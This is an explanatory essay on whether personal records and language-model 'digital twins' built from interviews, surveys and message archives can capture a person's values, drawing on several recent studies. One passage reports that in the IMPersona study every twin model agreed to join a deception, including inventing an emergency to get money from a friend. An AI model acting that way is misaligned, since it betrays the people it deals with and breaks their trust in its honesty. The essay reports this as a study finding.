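Much of a bank statement reflects people other than the account holder, since a large share of spending goes on bills and groceries, or on partners and children. Spending records are even less useful for checking an emulation. It would not need supermarkets and would probably not wear jewellery, so most of the 279 spending categories would be empty. If the emulation had money, its donations and loans to friends could still be compared with the original person's.

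### What more observations add

Bollich and colleagues averaged over many clips to reduce the noise from individual acts. They followed the psychologist Seymour Epstein, who showed around 1980 that averages of many acts are much more stable than single acts.

Suppose each act reflects a lasting tendency plus influences that vary from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness or being in a hurry. If one act has a reliability, *r*, of 0.2, the tendencies account for one part of the variation and the passing influences for four. When someone averages ten acts, the tendency stays the same, but the passing influences partly cancel and their contribution shrinks to a tenth, from 4 to 0.4. The reliability of the average is then 1 / (1 + 0.4), or about 0.71. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, which also gave the benefit of lengthening a questionnaire like Bainbridge's. For *k* acts,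 the reliability of the average is:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *k* = 10 and *r* = 0.2, this is 2 / 2.8, which is again 0.71. Thirty acts would give 0.88 and a hundred would give 0.96. Most of the benefit comes early, so ten years of data are less than ten times as good as one year.

The formula assumes that passing influences on different occasions are independent, but Hofmann and colleagues found signs that they are not. People who had been treated well were more likely than average to do something good later the same day. People who had done something good themselves were then less likely to do another good deed and more likely to do a bad one. Ten acts recorded on one day may therefore reveal less about a person than ten acts recorded in ten different weeks.

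Averaging also can't remove constant influences, such as a partner's shopping on a shared account. The spending study gives an idea of how much these matter. The average correlation across all the traits was 0.15 with one month of transactions and 0.19 with six. If the gain came only from averaging out passing influences, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that unlimited months of data would raise the correlation to only about 0.20. The published figures are rounded and a random forest need not follow the formula exactly, but a full year of data did no better than about 0.19. Most of the gap between spending and personality is therefore not due to a lack of transaction data.

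Averaging over many years can also hide a lasting change that belongs in the baseline. A man who became religious at fifty might have twenty years of records in which he never enters a church and ten in which he goes every week. The average would show him as moderately observant, which he never was. If the emulation went every week, a tester relying on the average would wrongly conclude that its values had changed. Testers would have to give more weight to recent records, which would make the baseline noisier.

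### How rarely a costly choice is recorded

Bollich and colleagues open their paper with a quotation that describes a moral life as the sum of countless everyday acts, plus an occasional moment that defines the person. The methods above sample everyday acts well but will almost certainly miss those defining moments.

Two weekends of recording would almost certainly miss a seriously costly moral choice, such as whether to report a friend's fraud. If a person faces one such choice a year, the chance that it falls within those four days is about 1 percent, and the device would also have to be switched on at the right minute. Hofmann and colleagues followed 1,252 people for three days each, or about ten years of life in total. Each of the five daily prompts covered only the past hour, so the whole study would have caught about three such choices, from three different people.

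Everyday speech does not make up for this. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* used EAR recordings of 542 Americans to measure how often people use moral language in conversation, and found that they rarely do. A person facing a hard choice may think it over for weeks and mention it aloud only once.

Records kept continuously for years, such as bank statements and Bell's archive, would at least cover the time when the choice was made, but summaries of them tend to obscure it. Gladstone and colleagues' method would treat £500 sent to a brother in trouble as a small share of the year's spending, whether the sender could easily spare it or had to go without a holiday. The machine-learning model would learn little from the payment, because few other people in the data had done the same thing. Finding it would take someone who already knew that it mattered. After a destructive scan, that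 could only be the brother or the emulation whose values were in question.

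## Long interviews and surveys as the basis for language-model twins

While a person is alive, an interviewer can ask them about their choices, such as sending their brother £500, and what they went without to make them. A language model can then read the transcript and try to answer new questions as the person would. If its answers match the person's own, the interview must have contained information that predicts them.

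*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. A 2026 revision used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a stricter set of test questions.

### The interview and the tests

Participants first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer called Isabella, which spoke its questions and transcribed the replies. Most of the questions came from the American Voices Project, an interview study of life in the United States. Park and colleagues chose this script because it was written independently of their tests. The script had 99 questions, each with a time limit. After each reply, a language model decided whether to move on or ask a follow-up. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, it might ask about a favourite trail. It asked an average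 of 82 follow-up questions per interview, and participants spoke an average of 6,491 words.

Much of the script covers family, work, health, money and politics, but a few questions deal directly with values. For one, participants had almost four minutes to describe a crossroads in their life, when several paths were open and their choice helped to define who they are. They then had to say whether they had made a conscious choice or it had "just happened". They had about two and a half minutes to discuss religion and spirituality. The last question, with a limit of 80 seconds, was what they valued most in life.

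The crossroads question is probably the most useful of these for a value baseline, because a full answer describes the options the person was choosing between, which letters and bank statements rarely do. However, people answer it years later, knowing how things turned out, and may forget an option or make the one they rejected sound worse than it was.

After the interview, participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and 44 questions about their Big Five traits. They also played five games for real money: the dictator game, both roles in the trust game, a public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each earns $6 if both cooperate and $4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns $2 and the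 other earns $8. Two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent their responses were over time.

Park and colleagues then made five twins of each person by giving the language model different information:

- five demographic facts (age, gender, race, political ideology and party)
- a short paragraph the person had written about themselves
- the interview transcript
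- the person's other survey answers
- the transcript and the survey answers together

The researchers never gave the model the answer it had to predict. They also removed 27 GSS questions that closely matched an interview question, such as whether the person was married, and scored the twins on the remaining 150.

### Two ways to express the same accuracy

The table shows the share of GSS questions on which each method chose the same answer as the person. The last two columns show that share relative to the person's own consistency.

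| Source of the answers | Exact matches | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

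Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92 percent, which makes the best twin sound almost as good as the person. But a program that knew nothing about anyone, and always gave the most common answer, would score 75 percent on that scale. The other calculation starts from what such a program could do:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 ≈ 67%

By this measure, the best twin closed two-thirds of the gap between predicting the typical answer and matching the person's own consistency, while the demographic twin closed almost none of it. This measure is more useful for a value baseline, which has to describe how one person differs from others.

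The 2024 version became known for a figure of 85 percent, which was the interview twins' accuracy divided by participants' own consistency. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* wrongly described people's answers and their twins' as "85 percent identical". On the 150 questions in the revised study, interview twins made with the older model, GPT-4o, matched people's answers 65.6 percent of the time.

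The 67 percent is probably a little high. The survey answers given to a twin came from the same session as the answers it was predicting, so a bad mood that day could have affected both. When Park and colleagues scored the twins against answers people gave two weeks later, accuracy fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent for the combined twins, from 69.3 to 67.7 percent for the survey twins, and by less than a percentage point for the interview twins. If guessing the most common answer is as accurate for the later answers as for the original ones, the combined twins closed about 56 percent of the gap. The later answers are the fairer test because a baseline is supposed to record lasting priorities.

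The researchers raised the score further, to 75.2 percent, by training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same GSS questions and also giving it the interviews and surveys. But nobody could train a model this way to predict a decision that no one else has faced, such as whether a particular woman would forgive her brother.

### What the interviews revealed and what the model guessed

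To find out where the accuracy came from, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and look for the answer to each of the 150 questions. Participants had stated the answer to about 10 percent of the questions and had stated or implied it for 41 percent. The share stated or implied was 70 percent for facts and behaviour but only 24 percent for social and moral attitudes, which people almost never stated outright.

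Two hours of conversation contained little direct evidence of people's moral opinions, so the model often had to infer them from related remarks. One participant said that nobody should be able to impose their morals on other people, which is a reasonable basis for guessing their view of prayer in schools. Another said they were very liberal in almost all situations, and the model took this as evidence of their view of the death penalty. This guess will be right for most liberals but wrong for one who supports the death penalty. A baseline would especially need to record that person's view, because nobody could guess it from their general politics.

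The interview twins did better than the survey twins on questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being, while the survey twins did better on attitudes. This is partly because one attitude often predicts another. For example, a survey twin predicting whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong had been given that person's answer about sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. The combined twins were the most accurate in every part of the survey, so the life story and the direct questions each added useful information.

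The Scientific American reporter took the same interview and then questioned a twin of himself made with the 2024 method. The twin correctly answered that his family had dogs when he was a child, apparently because he had mentioned camping trips in Colorado and his relatives' current dogs. Its answer about God was close to what he might have said. It also described falling onto a table of snacks at a college party, which never happened. All three answers were plausible guesses from the same few facts, and only the reporter could tell which were right.

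### Personality

The personality results look better than the GSS results partly because of how the researchers measured them. For each person, they correlated the twin's scores on the five traits with the person's own. The average correlation was 0.73 for demographic twins, 0.83 for interview twins, 0.82 for survey twins and 0.86 for combined twins, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves.

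Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin that gave everyone the same typical profile would also do well on this measure. Some of the 0.73 could have come from that. On the five-point scale, demographic twins missed people's scores by an average of 0.65 points, no better than a program that gave everyone the sample average. The error was 0.57 for interview twins, 0.49 for survey twins and 0.47 for combined twins, while people differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30. The combined twins therefore closed about half of the gap between 0.65 and 0.30.

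Testing twins on Schwartz's ten values would raise the same problem, because nearly everyone ranks some of the same values high. Testers would first have to subtract the typical profile to see whether a twin had captured anything specific to the person.

### Choices with money at stake

Of everything in the study, the five games came closest to showing how people act on their values, and the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of how people would play. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the twin's choice and the person's. The error was 0.27 for demographic twins, 0.28 for interview twins, and 0.29 for both survey twins and combined twins. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Predicting the sample average in each game gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices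 by 0.21. In the dictator game, an error of 0.29 would mean misjudging how much someone gave away by $1.45 out of $5.

A person's age, gender, race and politics predicted their play as well as thousands of their own words did. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to what they call hyper-rationality. Compared with people, the twins made choices closer to those that earn a player the most money, and adding interviews and surveys did not change this. They suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect behaviour under particular incentives. They cite earlier research in which a chance to improve one's reputation increased generosity more among fairly selfish people than among prosocial ones. Two people could describe themselves as equally generous and give equally in public, but give very different amounts anonymously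 to a stranger.

They propose adding hypothetical questions about dividing money between oneself and another person. These might well help, but they are so similar to the games that success would be little evidence that a twin could predict whether someone would lend money to a friend. They also propose adding records of observed behaviour, such as everyday computer use, which would be a more demanding test of whether personal records improve predictions.

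Another possible explanation is that the interviews contained too little relevant information. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. The script has questions about bills, savings and debts, but none about money people have given away or refused to lend. Results from the trained models lend this some support. After training on other participants' choices in the games, the smaller model had an error of 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographics alone. Training should have corrected a general tendency to play too rationally, so the small difference suggests that the interviews added little.

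That evidence is weak, however, because the trained models gave nearly everyone the same answer, even though they had the lowest errors of any model in the games. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models filled in personality questionnaires for particular people. Many models gave answers close to what people in general would give, and the study concluded that a low average error is not in itself evidence that a model can predict individuals' answers.

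The games may also be a poor test of people's values, since standard games predict behaviour outside the laboratory so weakly. Participants matched their own earlier choices more closely than any twin did, which shows that they did not play at random. But they could also have been consistent because they misread the rules the same way twice or remembered their choices from two weeks before.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking interviewees about times when they gave, lent or refused money. They could then use the twins to predict both game choices and a later real decision, such as a donation on a university registration form. If the new questions improved both predictions, the problem was probably the original interview script. If they improved only the donation prediction, the problem would more likely be the games.

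The study also tested how twins respond when a situation changes. In five experiments, each participant saw one of two versions of a situation. In one experiment, they read about a nursing home employee who had switched patients' medications either deliberately or by accident. The combined twins exaggerated the change's effect on people's responses by a median factor of 4.9, and the demographic twins by a factor of 8.2. A twin used to estimate how a person would have reacted to new circumstances would therefore tend to overestimate the reaction.

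### Shorter interviews and summaries

When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 percent of each interview transcript, GSS accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, and the average correlation for personality fell from 0.83 to 0.80. On the GSS, the shortened transcripts kept about three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics.

They also had a language model turn each transcript into a bulleted list of facts, which removed the person's way of speaking. Accuracy with these summaries was 68.7 percent, so nearly all of the information useful for predicting survey answers was in what people said rather than how they said it. But people often judge a twin mainly by how it speaks. Kiriluk's friend praised the model of him for its style and slang, while the Scientific American reporter complained that his twin did not speak like him.

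A 24-minute interview may not be enough for a baseline, because it might cover only a few subjects, while a random fifth of a long one still touches on many. An average over 150 survey questions also gives hardly any weight to a single story, so losing the coffee buyer's account of her resignation would damage the baseline but might not change the score.

### Twins tested on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on questions much less like the material used to make them. Their participants came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for which 2,058 Americans spent an average of almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. According to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the dataset has 500 questions for making each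 twin and 88 held-out questions in 17 tasks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that in the first tests the twins averaged 71.7 percent accuracy, or about 88 percent of the human retest benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the dataset's creators tested.

Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, misinformation, luxury goods and the use of algorithms in hiring. The twins, made with GPT-4.1, answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare. The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chooses 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin chooses 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. These scores are not comparable with those from the GSS test, which counted exact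 matches.

They also calculated the correlation across people between each person's answer and their twin's for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
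| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between twins given full data and twins given only demographics could have been due to chance. Full data improved the correlation, though it remained low. Correlation can improve without accuracy because twins can rank people correctly without getting close to their answers. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full-data twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are wrong by one point, but only the full-data twins show which person feels less in control. Someone comparing an emulation with a single original would care more about the one-point errors than about the order.

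Peng and colleagues found some distortions that could seriously mislead anyone who relied on a twin for evidence of values. The full twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person (an average difference of 0.175) than to the person's own (0.252). The model's defaults were also skewed, with twins more likely than people to say that others are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. The twin of a suspicious, ungenerous man would therefore probably seem kinder than he is. The correlations were lower on questions where one answer makes a person look good.

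Twins also tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance than for people at the extremes, whose values are often the most distinctive.

A better language model might not help much with this dataset. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained a separate conventional machine-learning program for each outcome, using the same background answers and up to 650 other people's responses to the question it had to predict. The average correlation was still below 0.29. A person's answers to more than 500 well-established questions evidently contained limited information about how they would respond to something new.

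### Why the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues repeated these tests in their revised study. As Peng and colleagues would have expected, the demographic twins agreed more often with a model given no information about the person (75 percent of the time) than with the person (61 percent). The combined twins agreed more often with the person (73 percent) than with that model (64 percent). When a twin's answer could match either the person or a demographic stereotype, twins made from people's short descriptions of themselves leaned 15.6 percentage points towards the stereotype, while the combined twins leaned 3.6 points towards the person. The combined twins also showed almost no political bias on average, but their answers varied less than people's, and they played the games as rationally as the demographic twins did.

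The newer language model is unlikely to be the main reason for the better results. Interviews and surveys together raised GSS accuracy over demographics by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and by 12.4 points with Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model improved every kind of twin by about four points, but the gain from personal information hardly changed. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and performance stayed modest.

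The test questions probably matter more. The GSS covers politics, religion and family, which the interviews also covered, and people's opinions on these subjects are correlated in well-known ways. The 19 new studies often asked participants to react to material they had not seen before. Park and colleagues accept that rich records are worth collecting when they cover the same topics as the later questions, and that an interview about fashion would not help to predict how someone exercises. An emulation would face many situations that its original never did, so the weaker results on new questions are the better guide to how a twin would perform in them. The GSS results are more relevant to a baseline whose makers know in advance which opinions they want to check.

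Peng and colleagues had also criticised the 2024 version because its data were not public, so outsiders could not judge how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Deleting the 27 questions partly answers this criticism. With them included, the interview twins would have scored 72.4 percent instead of 69.4. The researchers now give academics access to the survey answers and the twins' predictions, but they keep the interviews private to protect participants, so other teams cannot rebuild the interview twins. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and first analysed it before then.

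### More data and more relevant data

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used Twin-2K-500 to compare six language models. Average accuracy across the 17 tasks was between 67.8 and 72.0 percent, about the same as in the original test. But correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

The models also failed to reproduce some common human tendencies. One task tested omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. About 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine in the task's scenario, but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates between 0.2 and 9.4 percent for five models. A person who refuses on principle would therefore usually get a twin that accepts, even though the twin was given hundreds of their answers.

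Zhang and Ma also varied the information they gave the models for predicting Big Five answers. Information closely related to the Big Five worked nearly as well alone as everything available, and occasionally better. This fits the small loss from shortening the interviews. Someone collecting material for a value baseline would probably gain more from an extra hour about difficult choices than from one about housing and health insurance.

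Researchers can also make twins from surveys that people answered for other reasons. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has questioned many of the same households for decades. It has more than 900 answers per respondent from 2023 alone. They made twins of 500 people and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy, measured by distance as in the 19 new studies, was 78.8 percent. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found.

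The comparison favors the panel twins, because their held-out questions came from the same survey as the answers used to make them. Still, the result shows that a useful record does not have to come from a special interview. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that models did better with people's original questions and answers than with a written summary of each person. Summaries had reduced accuracy only slightly in the American interviews, but this finding is a reason to keep the originals. When Kinzinger and Hartmann added questions in order, starting with those whose answers varied most, the last quarter improved predictions only slightly. That order puts the questions that nearly everyone answers alike last, so for a baseline it has the same drawback as Turchin's rule of leaving out common traits.

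Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, got similar results with older people in France, Germany and Spain, though the support is not fully independent because two of the researchers also worked on the American interviews. Twins made from about 175 survey answers reproduced people's attitudes to retirement better than demographic twins did, and their answers varied more. But they still gave too few extreme answers and were too good at questions about numbers and finance. If a devout man gives tradition the highest rating, his twin may well give a more moderate answer to the next question about it. Anyone who makes a twin to use as a baseline should therefore also keep the person's original answers.

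## Language-model twins built from a person's own archive

The interview and survey twins depended on material that people produced for researchers. Many people already have ten years of messages on their phones, and a twin made from those would need no interview. Suppose a man's brother texts him to ask for £500. A twin of the man might get three things right:

- It might sound like him, with the same jokes and missing capital letters.
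- It might state his opinion, which is that relatives should help each other.
- It might choose as he did, which was to refuse because his brother never repaid the last loan.

A language-model twin can reproduce a person's jokes without making the choices that person would make. For a baseline of the person's values, the choices matter far more than the jokes. But most tests of archive twins have measured whether readers would take the twin's words for the person's own.

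### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

The simplest way to use an archive is to put it into the prompt, as a sideload does with its core facts. The model can then draw on anything in the archive, which suits biography and stated opinions. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept at most a million tokens when researchers used it for one of these twins, and ten years of messages can exceed that. Someone therefore often has to choose a sample or write a summary.

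Retrieval leaves the archive outside the model and searches it for each question. Software cuts the archive into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. This tends to capture specific things the person has said, but because it matches passages by subject, it can miss relevant evidence of their values in passages about something else. If the question is whether a woman would report a friend's fraud, the software might find her messages about fraud in the news and miss the one about driving back to a shop to return £20 of extra change.

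Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers turn the archive into examples, each consisting of a conversation up to some point and the reply that the person actually sent. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives the real replies a higher probability. For a reply of *n* tokens, training tries to reduce this sum, known as the loss:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*)

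Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the real reply, *p*₂ the probability of the second, and so on.

The loss weights every word equally, whether it expresses a decision or a habit of speech. Suppose the man answers his brother with "haha no mate", and each word is one token. If the model starts by giving each word a probability of 10 percent, the loss is about 6.9. After training, it might give "haha" and "mate" 90 percent each in their positions, and split the middle word evenly between "yes" and "no". The loss falls 87 percent, to about 0.9, although the model still predicts his answer about the loan no better than chance. Fine-tuning on everyday messages therefore tends to capture style first, because few messages contain a hard decision but all of them have a style.

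### A model of Daniel Dennett

In an early test of fine-tuning in 2022, researchers trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, on the published works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

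The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51 percent of the time, and 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Another 98 ordinary research participants scored close to chance when asked to distinguish the model's answers from a real philosopher's.

This test measured style and opinion together. An expert could reject an answer that stated Dennett's view in the wrong words, or accept one that sounded like him but stated a view he never held. Dennett was also unusually easy to model because he had spent decades arguing for his opinions in print, while most people's messages contain far less argument. The test also did not require the model to predict what Dennett would do.

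### The Individual Turing Test

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used private messages instead. A volunteer gave them an archive covering about ten years, which held 72,652 messages in 12,151 conversations after cleaning. They built five twins from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. One used retrieval, one used a memory system called A-Mem, and one used fine-tuning. Of the other two, one combined fine-tuning with retrieval and the other combined it with A-Mem.

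The volunteer and the twins answered the same 60 questions. Half were everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half were opinion questions, such as whether the volunteer cared more about facts or opinions when reading the news. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same using only a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics.

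The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's real answer first more often than any twin's. Even the best twin, which combined fine-tuning with A-Mem, did significantly worse than the volunteer. The strangers, who could judge only whether an answer suited someone with the volunteer's profile, significantly preferred the answers of the twin that used A-Mem without fine-tuning to the volunteer's own. A panel of psychologists examining a copy, as Rothblatt proposed, would start in much the same position as the strangers.

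The acquaintances ranked the twin with both fine-tuning and retrieval above the twin with retrieval alone in 69 percent of comparisons, and above the twin with fine-tuning alone in 61 percent. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly helps with style in everyday chat, while retrieval and memory help more with opinions. This conclusion is plausible but less secure than the rankings, because they tested the overall rankings for significance but not the difference between everyday chat and opinion questions.

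Their examples also show how hard it is to separate opinion from style. When asked about films, the fine-tuned twin named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval twin named action and fantasy, and the twin that combined both methods named science fiction. The choice of method changed the opinion as well as the wording. On another question, the volunteer preferred big cities to small ones. The fine-tuned twin replied that both had their appeal and asked the question back, while the A-Mem twin leaned towards big cities but said it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. Judges ranked the fine-tuned twin's evasive answer slightly higher, at an average position of 3.33 against 3.67, although the A-Mem twin's answer was closer to the volunteer's view.

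The test therefore measured how recognisable an answer was, and nobody marked the opinions right or wrong. Most of the opinions in these examples are also tastes, and someone can prefer big cities without having given up anything to live in one.

The rules for preparing the archive could matter more for values than for style. To make training examples, Guo and colleagues paired messages with replies that came within five minutes. A man might take a day to refuse his brother a large loan, and this rule would then separate the request from the refusal.

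They also varied how much history the best twin could use. Its answers improved as they added older messages, up to about eight years' worth, then levelled off and became slightly worse. But they judged the answers by how much the wording overlapped with the volunteer's real answers. That overlap is a reasonable guide to how many years of messages help a twin sound like someone, but not to how many help establish what that person values.

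### Conversations with people who know the person

A live conversation lets the judge ask follow-up questions. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built twins of 12 people in several ways. They had 114 judges chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or a twin of that person, then say which it was.

| Chat partner | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt and memory | 5.4% |
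| o1 with a prompt and memory | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt and memory | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the full history, no memory | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was by far the weakest of these models at general tasks, but with enough fine-tuning it passed most often. The prompted models were too polished and enthusiastic, and judges spotted them easily. The comparison is a little unfair to prompting, because those models had only 15 to 38 of the person's messages to copy the style from. All of these models are also old now.

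This study used a more elaborate memory than ordinary retrieval, which Shi and colleagues found often returned disconnected or outdated passages. A language model summarised conversations, grouped related summaries, and then wrote a general description of each group, such as someone's years of quiz competitions. During a chat, the software started from these descriptions and looked up the details it needed. When the topic required personal knowledge, judges rated the fully fine-tuned twin's humanness at 4.17 on a seven-point scale with this memory and 3.50 without it. On general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the twin scored slightly lower with memory than without it. We would expect this pattern if memory supplies facts and fine-tuning supplies style, but both differences could be due to chance.

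Two other findings bear more directly on values. The fine-tuned twins sometimes switched opinions in the middle of a conversation, perhaps because real messages often respond to events outside the chat. A tester could not compare an emulation's view with a twin's if the twin had no settled view. When the researchers asked the models to take part in deception, all of them agreed, even to inventing an emergency to get money. Most of the people they imitated would presumably not cheat a friend this way. A model could therefore pass the test with someone's voice and memories but without their honesty.

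Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, first tested how well people can imitate their friends. In ten groups of three, one person acted as judge and chatted for up to ten minutes with the other two, who used aliases. One behaved normally and the other pretended to be that person. Judges identified the real person in only 17 of 30 rounds, a result not distinguishable from guessing. The imitators fooled their friends in the other 13 rounds without taking on anyone's values, so passing as a person is weak evidence of sharing that person's values. Judges who guessed wrong were 72 percent confident on average, which is a reason for caution about the friend who found the model of Kiriluk so accurate.

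The researchers then built a twin of their lead author. Its archive held 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, and he had sent 39 percent of them. For each reply, the software retrieved the 50 most relevant passages and added them to a prompt that also contained his personality test scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography covering his ethical, religious and political beliefs. The twin used Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning.

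Twenty of his friends played the game without knowing that an AI was involved. When the twin competed with a human friend imitating the author, judges took the twin for the author in seven of ten rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The second is compatible with friends picking the real author anywhere from 43 to 82 percent of the time, so they may hardly be able to tell the two apart, or they may usually be able to.

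After the all-human games, Wellyanto and colleagues asked participants how they had decided. Most groups relied on word choice, typing habits such as spelling and emojis, and signs of conscientiousness or extraversion. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. They had little reason to, because the players' conversations were about working together to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum, and nobody had to choose between two things they cared about.

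When the twin failed, it often overdid the author's style, for example by using too many emojis. One friend noticed that it ignored a remark calling the players incompetent, whereas the author would have pushed back. The archive might have contained too little evidence of how he responds to insults, but the researchers had also told the model to stay on topic, which they think may have discouraged disagreement. Anyone who uses a twin as evidence of a person's values would have to check whether an apparent value came from the person or from the instructions.

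| Test | What counted as success | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett model | Readers took a generated answer for Dennett's | Style and opinion together |
| Guo and colleagues | Acquaintances ranked a generated answer first | Mainly style for everyday questions, style and opinion together for the others |
| Shi and colleagues | An acquaintance took the twin for the person | Style and personal knowledge |
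| Wellyanto and colleagues | A friend chose the twin as the real author | Mainly style and personality |

None of these tests measured choice or showed whether friends would notice if a twin's values were wrong. Researchers could find out by secretly changing one value in a convincing twin, for example by instructing it to put loyalty before honesty, and then having friends talk to both versions about a dilemma. If the friends could not tell which version was closer to the person, their approval of an emulation would also be weak evidence that it had the person's values.

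### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors and families face a similar problem when a patient can no longer say what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, leaving her brain badly damaged by lack of oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

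In many places, relatives in this position act as surrogates and are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. A 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, which Earp and colleagues cite, found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68 percent of the time. Earp and colleagues call surrogates only slightly better than chance, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance. If there are two options, 68 percent is clearly better than guessing, which would be right 50 percent of the time. But if 70 percent of people would refuse a treatment, always predicting refusal would be more accurate than the surrogates were.

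An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would use surveys to work out what people of the patient's age, gender and background usually want. Critics objected that this could misrepresent an unusual patient and would ignore the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4, a language model fine-tuned on material from or about the patient. This could include emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions, answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses, and experimental choices between treatments with different drawbacks. Relatives could fill some gaps. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how sure they would be.

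Earp and colleagues also suggest training the model more times on the medical material so that everyday text doesn't outweigh it. Someone building a twin for a value baseline could do the same with messages about decisions that required a sacrifice. They would first have to find those messages, preferably with the person's help.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to the fifteen responses the proposal drew in one journal and to other critics. One objection is that the P4 could predict a preference without understanding the reasons for it, and so would fail to respect the patient's autonomy. Their 2024 paper had already answered that we do not require relatives to understand those reasons. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him she wanted, doctors will act on it even if he never understood why.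 This is a good reply when the patient has said what she wants, but it is weaker when the model has to extend her views to a situation she never discussed, because her reasons may determine whether the old preference still applies. For example, a woman who refused a ventilator because she feared pain might accept one under sedation.

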